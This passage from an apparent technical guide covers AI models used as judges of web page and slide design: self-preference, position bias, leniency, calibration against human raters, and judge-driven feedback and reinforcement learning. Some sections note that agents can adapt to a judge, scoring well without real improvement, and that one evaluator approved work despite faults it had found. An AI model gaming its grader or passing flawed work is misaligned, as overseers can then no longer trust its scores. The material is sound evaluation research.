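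These ratings combine the results of 300 tasks, which evens out many errors. The score for a single booking page could vary much more. The clinic can run the judge three times and take the median, at about three times the judging cost.

Repeated runs reduce random errors, but they don't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. A judge based on a different model may help. The Qwen team tested its static judge with two models, and their rankings of eight coding models had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.93, which means they differed in the order of at most one pair. But both judges were Qwen models, so they may share weaknesses.

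Zhang and colleagues used models from two companies as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The two judges produced similar rankings but different scores. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Claude Sonnet 4 an average of 55.76, while the Qwen model gave it 78.86. A developer who switches judges halfway through a project could mistake a rise like this for better pages. If two judges disagree strongly about one page, the clinic can ask a person to look at it.

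### Leniency and self-preference

A lenient judge gives scores that are too high. A judge with self-preference favours its own work, or work by closely related models, over other work of equal quality. Suppose a page needs a score of 3 to go online. A lenient judge that adds a point to every score will pass a page that deserves a 2, but it will still rank the pages correctly. A judge that adds a point only to pages it made can also get the ranking wrong.

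*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. The test didn't measure how well the models judge work, but a model that can't meet a standard may also fail to notice where its own work falls short. So if the clinic asked the agent whether its own page was better than the designer's, a yes would be weak evidence.

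Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a graphic that Claude Fable 5.1 made in Epoch's previous round of tests after receiving many examples of Epoch's style. The graphic was cluttered and contained too much information to communicate well, while an Epoch designer's chart for the same task was clean and simple. If a model makes a crowded chart because it favors completeness over clarity, it may apply the same preference when it grades the chart.

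A judge that prefers its own page to a better one by a person might be recognising its own style, favouring model-made work in general, or failing to tell which work is better. The clinic could separate these causes by having the judge compare human pages with its own pages and with pages made by another company's model. Suppose people prefer the human page in 60% of the pairs in each set. If the judge prefers it in 35% of the pairs in each set, its bias isn't specific to its own work. If it prefers the human page in 35% of the pairs with its own pages but 60% of the pairs with the other model's, self-preference is the more likely explanation.

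The scores in *ArtifactsBench* contain a possible case of self-preference. The table shows four models' scores from the two judges, with each model's place among the four:

| Maker | Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) as judge | Qwen2.5-VL-72B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 56.79 (1st) | 71.01 (4th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.76 (2nd) | 78.86 (1st) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.19 (3rd) | 73.80 (2nd) |
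| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 51.62 (4th) | 73.78 (3rd) |

Gemini ranked its own work first, and the Qwen model ranked Gemini's work last. That fits self-preference, but Gemini was also the more accurate judge in the tests with engineers, so its ranking may be right. The finished version of Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored the work of OpenAI's GPT-5 above its own, with averages of 72.55 and 57.74.

Using a more capable judge may not help. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse. But the bias can be small. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) trained models to have different characters and found that they only slightly favoured stories by their own character or model family. Judges with different characters also gave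 different scores to identical stories. Stories are different from web pages, so the clinic would need to measure the bias on its own material.

Instructions can make a judge less lenient. The Qwen team tells its static judge to choose the lower score when in doubt. A feature that exists but doesn't work gets between 2 and 5 out of 10, and anything the judge describes as "partial" can't score above 7. A stricter version of the instructions, which also tells the judge to confirm that the code produces the right result, lowered the scores and spread them out more but didn't change the ranking of models. Strict instructions can correct scores that are too high overall, but they probably won't remove a preference for one maker.

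### Separating the maker from the judge

The simplest way to separate the judge from the agent is to start a new session with the same model and give it the page without the conversation in which the agent built it. The judge then can't rely on the agent's claim that it tested the calendar. Such claims can still reach the judge in other ways. For example, Zhang and colleagues give their judge the full answer from the model being graded, which can include an explanation of how the artifact works. The clinic should give the judge only the code, with comments such as "calm, accessible design" removed.

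A new session has the same preferences and blind spots as the old one. A judge from another company removes the most direct form of self-preference, but its preferences may still be similar, as the likeness between models' designs in the study by Rusia and colleagues suggests. It may therefore favor the layout the first model chose and be just as lenient towards model-made work.

Using a separate judge doesn't improve the evidence either. A judge from any company can miss the broken calendar if it receives only the opening screenshot. But a separate judge lets a developer make the grading stricter without changing the agent, as Anthropic did when it tuned an evaluator.

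A separate judge can also help decide when to stop revising. IBM describes an informal experiment by TryAI in which models drew pictures and reviewed their own work. Gemini 3.6 Flash reviewed its copy of the Mona Lisa 22 times, but its best score came at around the fifth attempt, and the later reviews made the picture worse. Claude Fable 5 reviewed its copy 27 times, but its score hardly changed after the fifth. The clinic can save every draft and have a separate judge choose the best one, so that a good page isn't lost to later changes.

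## Checking a model judge against people

Keeping the judge separate from the agent doesn't show whether its verdicts are right. To find out, the clinic can compare them with patients' verdicts on the same pages:

1. Set aside 100 pairs of pages and have six patients vote on each pair. Include good and bad drafts from every agent that the judge will grade. Nobody should use these pairs to adjust the judge's instructions, or the judge may do well on them and badly on new pages.
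2. Leave out one patient at a time and count how often that patient agrees with the majority of the other five. This is the yardstick.
3. Run the judge on the same pairs and compare its choices with the same majorities.
4. Run each pair again with the pages in the opposite order.
5. Count the judge's errors separately for each agent.

If patients match the majority on 75% of pairs, a judge that matches it on 73% does nearly as well as they do, even though 73% looks poor next to 100%.

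A hundred pairs give only a rough estimate of how often the judge agrees with the majority. If it agrees on 80 of them, the 95% interval runs from 71% to 87%. A test that finds no significant difference between the judge and the patients may be too small to detect one. *AI Judges in Design* (2026), which examines whether models can replace experts in judging early design sketches, therefore includes equivalence tests. To run one, the clinic would choose the largest gap it can accept, say 5 points, and approve the judge only if the whole interval for the gap lies within that limit.

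### How judges did on web pages in 2025

Li and colleagues ran a check like this for their benchmark WebDevJudge. Experts preferred the first page in 269 of its 654 pairs and the second in 276, and rated the other 109 as ties. A judge that always chose the second page would therefore match the experts on 42.2% of pairs. The table shows how often some of the judges, all models from 2025 or earlier, matched the experts.

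| Judge | Scoring one page at a time | Comparing two pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.2% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 54.6% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 65.8% |
| An agent that operates the pages | 60.6% | Not tested |
| People | Not tested | 84.6% |

The best judge was about 14 points below people. Ties may explain part of the gap, because a judge that never called a tie could match at most 83.3% of the verdicts.

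Comparing two pages beat scoring them separately by more than 8 points on average, and human raters also do better when they compare.

When comparing two pages, judges that only named the better one agreed with the experts about as often as judges that used scales or rubrics. Rubrics helped far more in the study by Dai and colleagues, where the judges could check the work against a recording.

The judges relied mostly on the code. When comparing pages, GPT-4.1 scored 69.6% with the code alone and 60.6% with the opening screenshots alone. This partly reflects the experts' instructions, which usually put working functions before looks. A clinic that wants to grade calmness can't assume that a judge with a good WebDevJudge score will grade it well.

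#### Swapping the pages

Li and colleagues told the judges to ignore the order of the pages, but the order still affected their verdicts. These figures are for judges that named a winner without written criteria:

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first page | Favoured the second page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.6% | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.3% | 0.9% | 15.8% |
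| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.1% | 11.6% | 4.3% |

GPT-4.1 strongly preferred whichever page came second, yet its overall agreement with the experts changed by only 0.3 points when the researchers swapped the pages. The experts chose the first and second pages about equally often, so the bias helped on some pairs and hurt on others. A model judge can therefore have a strong preference for one position that doesn't show up in its accuracy on a balanced test.

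The experts had called ties no more often on the pairs where the judges reversed themselves than on the other pairs, so the judges were inconsistent even when one page was clearly better.

The preferred position varies between tests. In *PRIMEAPE* (November 2026), a benchmark of written answers, model judges favoured the first answer on every criterion and gave the same verdict in both orders in only 62% to 70% of comparisons. They also favoured longer answers, choosing them 68.7% of the time when people called a tie and the judge didn't. A judge of web pages might favour the page with more sections.

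Recording a tie for each reversed verdict leaves fewer comparisons with a winner. In *WARP* (2026), another study of written text, 46% of Claude Sonnet 4's comparisons ended as ties under this rule. When the study's five judges did pick a winner, they agreed with one another 85% to 100% of the time. The clinic could accept those verdicts and ask patients to judge the ties.

#### Reading the code and operating the page

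Li and colleagues also tested whether judges could tell if a particular feature of a page worked. The 502 test cases revealed opposite weaknesses:

| Judge | Share of its "works" verdicts that were right | Share of working features it recognised | All verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 72.1% | 90.0% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reading the code | 69.6% | 93.5% | 73.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, operating the page | 82.4% | 70.3% | 75.1% |

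GPT-4.1 and UI-TARS-1.5 were right equally often, but GPT-4.1 passed more broken features and UI-TARS-1.5 failed more working ones.

The researchers tried combining the two judges by accepting an interactive feature if either one passed it. With GPT-4.1, agreement on which page was better rose only from 65.0% to 66.2%. The rule handles one of the two weaknesses poorly, because when the code reader wrongly passes a feature, the other judge can't overrule it. For a feature as important as choosing a day, the clinic could require both judges to pass it and have a person check any disagreement.

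Both types of judge could also be too literal. One rubric required a row for rating a "Demonstration", and the page had the same row under the name "Presentation". People followed their instructions and accepted it, but both types of judge rejected it.

### Newer judges

Tests from 2026 suggest that judges have improved but still fall short of people on individual verdicts:

- *WebCompass* (2026), from April, compared three Claude models with people on 200 samples of web coding. Claude Opus 4.5's scores correlated with people's at 0.93 to 0.96, Claude Haiku 4.5's at 0.76 to 0.81. Opus cost $4.66 per sample and Haiku $1.02.
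- *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), from September, measured agreement with the majority of human annotators. Kappa was at most 0.48 for GPT-5.4 and 0.591 for GPT-5.5. Two expert annotators agreed with each other at 0.724 on average.
- *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), from October, tested Gemini 3 Flash on people's preferences between web pages. It matched 65.6% of them from the code alone and 69.1% when it could also interact with the pages.

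The correlations in *WebCompass* look close to perfect, but they don't measure how lenient the model judge is, and they may be high partly because the samples differed greatly in quality.

The September study describes GPT-5.5 as reaching 82% of the human level, because the model's agreement score of 0.591 is 82% of the human score of 0.724. This comparison favours the model, because its score measures agreement with the majority verdict, which is usually easier to match than one person's, while the human score measures agreement between individuals. Comparing each expert with the majority of the others, as in the clinic's second step, would probably set a higher standard.

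Gemini 3 Flash's 69.1% can't be compared directly with the 70.3% on WebDevJudge, because the labels differ. If the labels are single visitors' votes, even experts would match them only some of the time. In the study by Li and colleagues, annotators without a rubric agreed with such votes on 77.4% of pairs, excluding ties.

None of these three tests included the strongest models of late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also far behind experts on the artworks and photographs in the Visual Aesthetic Benchmark.

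### Good rankings from unreliable verdicts

A judge can rank agents correctly even if many of its individual verdicts are wrong. Suppose agent A really builds the better page for 70% of briefs, and the judge picks the better page 65% of the time, whichever agent made it. The judge will choose A in

0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 56% of comparisons.

Over 671 briefs, A should win by about 376 to 295. The judge gets about 235 of these comparisons wrong, but if its errors are independent, the chance that B wins overall is well under 1%. The errors also make A's lead look smaller than it is. With only 20 briefs, B could easily win by chance.

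The Qwen team's static judge in *The Verification Horizon* shows how far apart the two kinds of accuracy can be. The team compared its rankings of eight models, and its verdicts in 15,698 individual contests, with people's:

| Model used as judge | Rank correlation with people | Agreement on individual contests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.81 | 40.4% to 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.905 | 34.2% to 36.1% |

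Agreement below 50% is worse than tossing a coin only if every contest has a winner. In that case, the judge would usually be picking the loser and would tend to rank the models in reverse. In these figures, a contest probably counts as a disagreement when only the people or only the judge called it a tie. In an invented example, people call 40 of 100 contests ties, and the judge always names a winner because its average scores are almost never equal. If it is right about 39 of the other 60, its agreement is 39% overall but 65% when people have a preference. The clinic should report both numbers.

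Qwen3.6-Max ranked the models slightly better than Qwen3.7-Plus but did worse on individual contests. The difference in ranking is tiny. Based on Kendall's tau, the team's other rank measure, Qwen3.6-Max put three of the eight models' 28 pairs in the wrong order and Qwen3.7-Plus put four.

Contra Labs reports an even higher correlation for its Frontier Design Benchmark, 0.94 between scores from a 35-dimension rubric and designers' ratings of the models. But the November 2026 ratings fall into two groups, with eight entrants at 1638 or above, nine at 1434 or below, and none in between. A score that only sorted the entrants into those two groups would correlate with the ratings at about 0.9. The 0.94 is therefore good evidence that the rubric separates strong models from weak ones, but weak evidence that it can order the seven entrants between 1638 and 1739. It also doesn't show how often the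 rubric picks the design that designers prefer for a given brief.

Judges can also agree on a ranking while disagreeing about individual items. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow written instructions, three judges ranked 14 models almost identically, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. Their kappas on individual items were only 0.53 to 0.64.

Rankings are less stable when the models' scores are close. *Omni2Web* (2026), a website benchmark from September, graded the same six models with different judges. On one component, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked second with a score of 70.89 when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge, but last with 69.39 when GPT-5.5 was the judge.

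### Which accuracy each use needs

The clinic should test the judge on the decision it will make:

| Use | What the judge must get right | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between agents | Each agent's average over many briefs | Rank correlation, and errors for each agent |
| Reporting how many pages are acceptable | The overall pass rate | Whether false passes and false fails balance |
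| Choosing the best of several drafts | The top draft for one brief | How often it picks people's favourite, and how much worse its other picks are |
| Blocking bad pages | Each page it passes | The share of passed pages that people reject |
| Giving rewards in training | The order of attempts at the same brief | Rank correlation within each brief, and whether the scores differ enough |

A judge that is better for one use can be worse for another. The Qwen team compared two model judges on long programming tasks, using existing unit tests as the standard. Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best of up to four attempts 67.3% of the time, compared with 54.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But when each judge kept only the attempts it scored at least 8, the attempts DeepSeek kept averaged slightly higher on the unit tests, at 0.611 against 0.595. This test covered code rather than appearance, but the same conflict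 can arise with any judge.

A strict judge can be useful when the clinic has plenty of drafts, because losing some good ones matters less than publishing a bad one. With only three drafts, it may reject them all. In training, a judge that gives every attempt a 2 may be right about their faults, but its scores don't help the agent learn which attempts are better.

*Legal Research Bench* (2026), which grades legal research against lists of requirements, needed a judge to produce the pass rate it would report. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with experts slightly more than GPT-5.4 did, with kappas of 0.726 and 0.715. But Gemini made more than three false fails for every false pass, while GPT-5.4 made about 1.3. The benchmark used GPT-5.4, whose pass rate of 66.3% was close to the experts' 67.7%. The balance between false fails and false passes matters especially when an answer must meet every requirement.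 If a judge wrongly fails 3% of satisfied requirements and its errors are independent, it will fail about 26% of answers that meet all ten requirements on a list.

### Errors that favour one system

Random errors largely cancel out over many briefs, but an error that favours one agent doesn't. *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (Ren, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) reports a check for this second kind of error. The team had particular reason to check because they were comparing rivals with their own system, Design Anything, which helps an agent keep up to 24 artifacts in one design project consistent.

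Before looking at agreement by system, the researchers set an entry threshold. A judge had to agree with designers on at least 85% of items, with a kappa of at least 0.60. Two professional designers independently labelled outputs from three systems, and both judges passed:

| | Do two images show the same thing? | Does a set share colours, fonts and other visual rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Items that both designers labelled | 103 | 112 |
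| Kappa between the designers | 0.931 | 0.893 |
| Items on which the designers agreed | 99 | 104 |
| Kappa between judge and designers on those items | 0.887 | 0.885 |
| Raw agreement on those items | 93.9% | 92.3% |

The judge's test was slightly easier than the designers' because it excluded the items on which the designers disagreed. There were few such items, so this can't have changed the result much.

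The researchers also compared the judges' errors for each system. The image judge overstated the match rate for all three, by 2.9 percentage points for Design Anything and OpenDesign and by 14.3 for JarvisHub. With about 33 pairs per system, that is roughly one extra match for each of the first two and five for JarvisHub. The other judge scored Design Anything 9.2 points lower than the designers did on a 100-point scale, and scored the two rivals about 2 points higher. A high kappa alone would not have shown the 9-point penalty. Neither judge's errors favoured the researchers' own system.

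A judge can pass this test and still measure something that clients don't value much. OpenDesign scored 88.3 for shared visual rules and JarvisHub scored 65.4. But when twelve designers who didn't know which system had made each set chose which whole set they would hand to a client, JarvisHub's estimated preference was 49.1% and OpenDesign's was 21.8%.

Ren and colleagues didn't check their aesthetics judge against designers. The judge rated JarvisHub's images higher than OpenDesign's, but the published scores put OpenDesign ahead, 82.3 to 80.2. The researchers had multiplied each system's average rating by the share of requested artifacts it delivered, which was 95.2% for OpenDesign and 87.6% for JarvisHub. Dividing by that share gives average ratings of about 86 for OpenDesign and 92 for JarvisHub. When a total score conflicts with people's preferences, the clinic should check its scoring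 formula before blaming the judge.

#### Separating strictness from favouritism

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a visual reasoning test from October, separates a judge's general strictness from its bias for or against one system. Three judges graded the same five models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra gave GPT-6 Astra, also from OpenAI, 50.8%, while the judges from Anthropic and Google gave it 53.8% and 54.2%, an average of 54.0%. GPT-5.6 Terra's score was 3.2 points lower than that average, but its scores were 2.4 points lower than the other judges' across all five models. Subtracting this general strictness leaves 0.8 points, so GPT-5.6 Terra graded its own maker's model slightly more strictly than the rest.

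By the same calculation, Claude Opus 5 favoured Claude Fable 5 by 1.1 points and marked its own answers down by 0.4 points. These differences are small, but the judges had reference answers, which leave less room for favouritism than a question about whether a page looks calm. The method also can't detect a bias that all three judges share, so the clinic should use verdicts from patients, rather than from other models, as the standard.

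### Weak agreement hidden by middling scores

*TO-Agents* (Stewart, Chen and Ahmed, 2026) describes a model judge whose average scores look right but whose individual scores don't. The paper's agents adjust software that works out where a structure needs material, aiming to make a phone stand and a supporting beam branch like trees. Gemma 3 27B, a small Google model from 2025, scored each design from 1 to 5, and four people scored the same designs under the same instructions.

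| | Phone stand | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average score | 3.04 | 3.00 |
| People's average score | 3.15 | 2.97 |
| Judge and person gave the same score | 32% | 20% |
| Kappa between judge and people | 0.138 | −0.062 |
| Kappa between two people | 0.24 to 0.58 | 0.22 to 0.32 |

The judge's averages are nearly equal to people's, but a judge that gave every design a 3 would have come almost as close. 89% of the judge's scores were between 2 and 4, while people used the extremes more often. For the beam, the most common combination was a 2 from a person and a 3 from the judge.

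Kappa is a strict measure here because it doesn't account for how close two scores are. The judge's score was within one point of a person's 72% of the time for the phone stand and 68% of the time for the beam. These figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because a score of 3 is within one point of every score except 1 and 5.

Stewart and colleagues argue that the judge is still useful for showing whether designs are improving. The phone stand results support this, because people's scores and the judge's scores both rose over the revisions. For the beam, people's scores rose but the judge's average fell from 3.3 to 3.1. An agent that relied on this judge would have learned little about whether its changes to the beam were working.

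The clinic can check for this problem by plotting how often its judge and its patients give each score. If the judge hardly ever gives a 1 or a 5, clearer descriptions of those levels may help. The clinic could also switch to comparisons, which force the judge to choose between two pages that would otherwise both get a 3.

### Correcting a pass rate

If the clinic knows how often its judge errs in each direction, it can correct an overall pass rate. Suppose the judge passes 70% of 1,000 new pages. On the set-aside pages, it passed 90% of those that patients accepted, which is its sensitivity, and failed 60% of those they rejected, which is its specificity. It therefore wrongly passes 40% of bad pages. If the true share of good pages is *p*, then

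0.70 = 0.90*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*)

and *p* = 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%. The general formula is

true share = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Counting the pages confirms the result. The judge passes 540 of the 600 good pages and 160 of the 400 bad pages, or 700 in total. A specificity of 0.6 is realistic. In the September study of interface recommendations, GPT-5.4 had a false positive rate of 0.43, which is a specificity of 0.57.

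The correction gives the share of good pages but doesn't identify them. Of the 700 pages that passed, 160 are bad, and the clinic can't tell which without more checks.

The estimate also depends on how many pages people have labelled. If the specificity of 0.6 comes from 50 pages that people rejected, its 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.72. The corrected share could then be anywhere from 44% to 68%, even if the sensitivity is exactly right. This range widens as the judge gets weaker. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge passes good and bad pages equally often, and the formula divides by zero.

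The correction fails most seriously when the new pages differ from the labelled ones. Suppose a new agent's bad pages look polished but have calendars that don't respond, and the judge catches only 40% of them. If it still passes 70% of all pages, the true share of good ones is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%. The clinic would keep reporting 60% because it still uses the old specificity. For the same reason, the clinic shouldn't apply one correction to two agents if the judge is more lenient towards one of them.

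When the error rates are wrong, the formula sometimes gives an impossible answer. With these error rates, the judge should pass between 40% of pages, if all are bad, and 90%, if all are good. A pass rate of 35% would give a true share of good pages of −10%. A small sample can produce such a result by chance, but over 1,000 pages it would mean that the error rates no longer apply. A wrong specificity can also produce a plausible answer, as it did with the new agent, so the clinic should have patients label a fresh sample whenever the agent, the judge or the type of page changes.

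## Using perceptual judgements to improve or train an agent

A developer can use verdicts from people or a model judge in three ways:

| Use | What the developer does with the verdict | What improves |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Gives it to the agent, which revises its draft | The page |
| Filter | Keeps the best pages and trains the agent to imitate them | The agent |
| Reward | Trains the agent to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely | The agent |

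The clinic wants one booking page, so it only needs feedback. A company whose agent builds pages for thousands of clients could use all three.

With any of them, it matters who measures the improvement. An agent that has adapted to one judge will score well with that judge even if patients see no difference.

### Feedback on a draft

For the booking page, feedback could work like this:

1. The agent builds a draft.
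2. The judge opens it at phone size, tries to book, and scores the six criteria.
3. The judge gives the submit button a 2 and explains that it sits below the cancellation policy.
4. The agent moves the button, and the judge scores the new draft.
5. The loop ends when the scores stop rising, and the clinic keeps the best draft.

An engineer at Anthropic described a loop of this kind in March 2026. One agent, the generator, built a web page. Another, the evaluator, operated the page in a browser, scored it and wrote a critique. Both had the same four criteria in their instructions:

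- **Design quality:** whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with a mood of its own
- **Originality:** whether the page shows deliberate choices instead of templates and default settings
- **Craft:** whether the spacing, contrast and hierarchy of text are sound
- **Functionality:** whether users can find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing

The engineer emphasised design quality and originality because Claude already did well on the other two criteria but tended to produce bland designs. The clinic would probably want the opposite emphasis. The engineer also gave the evaluator examples with detailed score breakdowns to bring its scores closer to the engineer's own taste, and this reduced drift between rounds as well.

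Each page went through 5 to 15 rounds, and a full run could take four hours. After each round, the generator either refined its design or started again in a different style. On a website for a Dutch art museum, the generator had produced a polished dark page by the ninth round, much as the engineer had expected. In the tenth, it replaced the page with a 3D room where visitors move between galleries through doorways. Scores generally rose and then levelled off, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

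The evaluator needed more tuning when the engineer used the loop to build complete apps. In early runs, it found real faults, decided they weren't serious and approved the work anyway. It also missed faults because it tested only superficially. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed its instructions to correct them. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of this, and some faults still got through.

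An agent working without this loop produced the game editor that ignored the player's input. The version built with the loop cost over 20 times as much, and the engineer could play the game. But that version also had a planning agent, which expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer found the evaluator unnecessary for tasks that the generator could already do reliably.

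This is the account of one engineer who wrote the criteria, calibrated the evaluator and judged the results, not a controlled study. Even the first drafts were noticeably better than pages built without the criteria, so part of the improvement came before any feedback. Outsiders could have measured the improvement from feedback by comparing first and last drafts without knowing which was which.

In *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, Sansford (2026) used a model to criticise rendered pages and got improvements of up to 17.8% over three rounds of feedback.

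How much a judge's feedback helps depends partly on how good the first draft is. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, had an automatic judge play small browser games and criticise them. Games by an open Qwen model rose from 68.8 to 75.2 out of 100 after two rounds of feedback, then fell to 74.2 after a third. After the researchers trained the model, its first drafts scored 75.3, and three rounds of feedback added only 1.6 points.

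Feedback improves one page at a time, so a developer has to repeat it for every new brief. Sansford also trained the model to write better pages without the critic, and this kept 25% of the gain.

### Selecting training examples

A filter uses verdicts to choose what the agent learns from. The usual method, rejection sampling fine-tuning, has three steps:

1. The agent builds several pages for each brief.
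2. The judge picks the best one, and the developer discards the others.
3. The developer trains the agent to produce the chosen pages when given the same briefs.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team did this with four pages per brief and its interactive judge, which scores recordings of a page in use. An unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Plus improved from 78 to 84 on the team's human evaluation and from 1509 to 1545 on its automated benchmark. If the benchmark's scale works like Elo, a 36-point gain means the new version should beat the old one in about 55% of direct comparisons.

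The human result is the stronger evidence because people measured it, while a model chose the training pages. But the team reports no comparison with a model trained on one page picked at random from each group of four, so some of the six points may come from extra training instead of the judge's choices. For long programming tasks, using a different judge, the team found that selected examples worked better than the same number of random ones.

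A filter can select only from what the agent already produces. If one in ten of its booking pages is good, a set of four contains at least one good page 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴), and a set of sixteen does 81% of the time. In the remaining sets, even the best page is bad, so the developer should also require a minimum score.

Filtering can also follow reinforcement learning. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a model whose developers used both to improve its slides. Overall, people preferred its slides to those of the earlier GLM-4.5, with a win rate of 67.5%. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the win rate doesn't measure the effect of the slide training.

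### Scoring pages against their group

Filtering discards the bad pages, but reinforcement learning also uses them, as examples of what to avoid. Many systems that build pages or slides use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same brief:

1. The agent builds a group of pages for one brief, often eight.
2. The grader gives each page a reward.
3. A program calculates each page's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
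4. Training makes the code in pages with a positive advantage more likely and the code in pages with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each change and usually penalises the agent for moving far from the original model.

Here is an invented group of four booking pages, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87:

| Page | Reward | Difference from average | Advantage |
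|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +2 | +1.07 |
| B | 4 | +1 | +0.53 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D, which doesn't load | 0 | −3 | −1.60 |

Training encourages pages like A and B, discourages pages like D, and does neither for pages like C. If B had been in a group with three pages that scored 5, its advantage would have been −1.73, and training would have discouraged it. The method therefore depends on the order and spacing of scores within a group. If a judge adds one point to every page's score, training is unaffected, as long as no score hits the top of the scale.

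If all four pages score 3, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. *CogEvol* (2026), which generates slides and interactive lessons, keeps the training signal from vanishing by adding a small random amount to the advantages, but these amounts contain no information about which slide is better. A judge that can distinguish good pages from slightly better ones would be more useful.

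Rewards also need a rule for gates. *WebVibe* (2026) calculates

reward = *g* × (0.5*F* + 0.5*V*)

where *g* is 1 if the site renders and 0 if it doesn't, *F* is the share of functional checks it passes and *V* is its visual similarity to the reference. A site that crashes gets nothing, however good its code looks. *WebGen-R1* (2026) applies its structural checks first and asks a model to judge looks only if the site renders, which also reduces the cost of judging.

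### ReLook

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined feedback with a reward. During training, the agent wrote a page, and a program took three screenshots about a second apart. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored the screenshots and suggested changes. The agent then revised the page, and a revision counted only if it scored higher than every earlier version. If it didn't, the agent could try up to ten times before the system stopped and kept the best version.

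The reward was the average score of the accepted versions, or zero if any required screenshot was invalid. Answers longer than 12,000 tokens (pieces of text or code) lost part of the reward, and those over 14,000 lost all of it. The share of pages that rendered rose from about 40% to 80% during training.

In GRPO, giving a broken page a zero also changes the other pages' advantages. In the clinic's group of four, A's advantage is 0.53 higher than B's, but it would be 1.22 higher without the broken page D. When many pages crash, training mostly teaches the agent to make pages that load, and differences in looks have more influence later.

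The researchers added the parts of their method one at a time to a small Qwen model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the results on 300 tasks from ArtifactsBench:

| Version | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 21.59 |
| With a visual reward | 24.89 |
| With zero reward for invalid screenshots | 25.84 |
| With only improving revisions accepted | 27.88 |

The judge that measured these gains came from a different company than the judge that trained the model. But both judges applied the same rubric to similar screenshots, so the scores could hide a weakness they share.

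The full system also had help from the critic during the test. Without it, the system scored 25.44, only 0.55 points above the version with just a visual reward. Most of the extra gain on this test therefore came from feedback on the page being graded, not from what the model had learned. Removing the critic also cut the average time per page from 123 seconds to 18.

Five people also compared pages made by the original and trained models on 100 tasks, without knowing which model had made which page. By majority vote, the trained model's page was better on 50 tasks, equally good on 30 and worse on 20. This is better evidence of a real improvement than the automatic scores, although it doesn't show which part of the system was responsible.

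### Separate graders for code, looks and interaction

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, divided the reward among three graders:

| Grader | What it does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | A program checks the syntax and gives 1 or −1 | 0.1 |
| Static look | GPT-5 scores a full-page screenshot for how well it follows the request, its looks and its structure | 0.8 |
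| Interaction | An agent based on GPT-4o tries up to three important controls and gives a point for each that responds correctly | 0.1 |

The researchers limited the interaction test to three controls because such agents often failed. The look score has a weight of 0.8, while syntax and interaction have 0.1 each. Suppose all three scores run from 0 to 1, and two booking pages pass the syntax check. A page with a look score of 0.9 and no working controls gets 0.1 + 0.72 = 0.82. A plainer page with a look score of 0.7 and all its controls working gets 0.1 + 0.56 + 0.1 = 0.76, so training would favour the unusable page.

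The researchers first trained two small models on a large set of examples and then applied GRPO. The smaller one, AesCoder-4B, improved from 73.26 to 81.92 for static appearance on the researchers' own benchmark, slightly above GPT-5's 81.03. But the benchmark used the same GPT-5 and GPT-4o graders as the reward, so a model that had learned to produce pages that GPT-5 rates highly would score well whether or not people liked the pages more.

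AesCoder did less well with human judges. On 100 tasks per rival, it won just over 55% of comparisons against two larger open models and about half against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. That is a good result for such a small model. However, the human test didn't include AesCoder's starting model, so it doesn't measure how much the training improved the pages.

The study also compared the reward with filtering. The 4B model's total across the three parts of the static score was 78.1 after learning from examples, 79.3 after filtering and 81.9 after GRPO with all three graders. GRPO with a simpler reward based only on the code gave 79.0, slightly less than filtering. The better graders therefore seem to have mattered more than the choice of GRPO.

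### When the judge is also the examiner

Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AeSlides*, tested what happens when the same judge trains and measures a model. They trained a slide generator with programs that detect four faults: the wrong page proportions, large empty areas, overlapping elements and lopsided layouts. The share of slides with the right proportions, a measure the model was trained on, rose from 36% to 85%, but people's average score for the slides rose only from 3.31 to 3.56.

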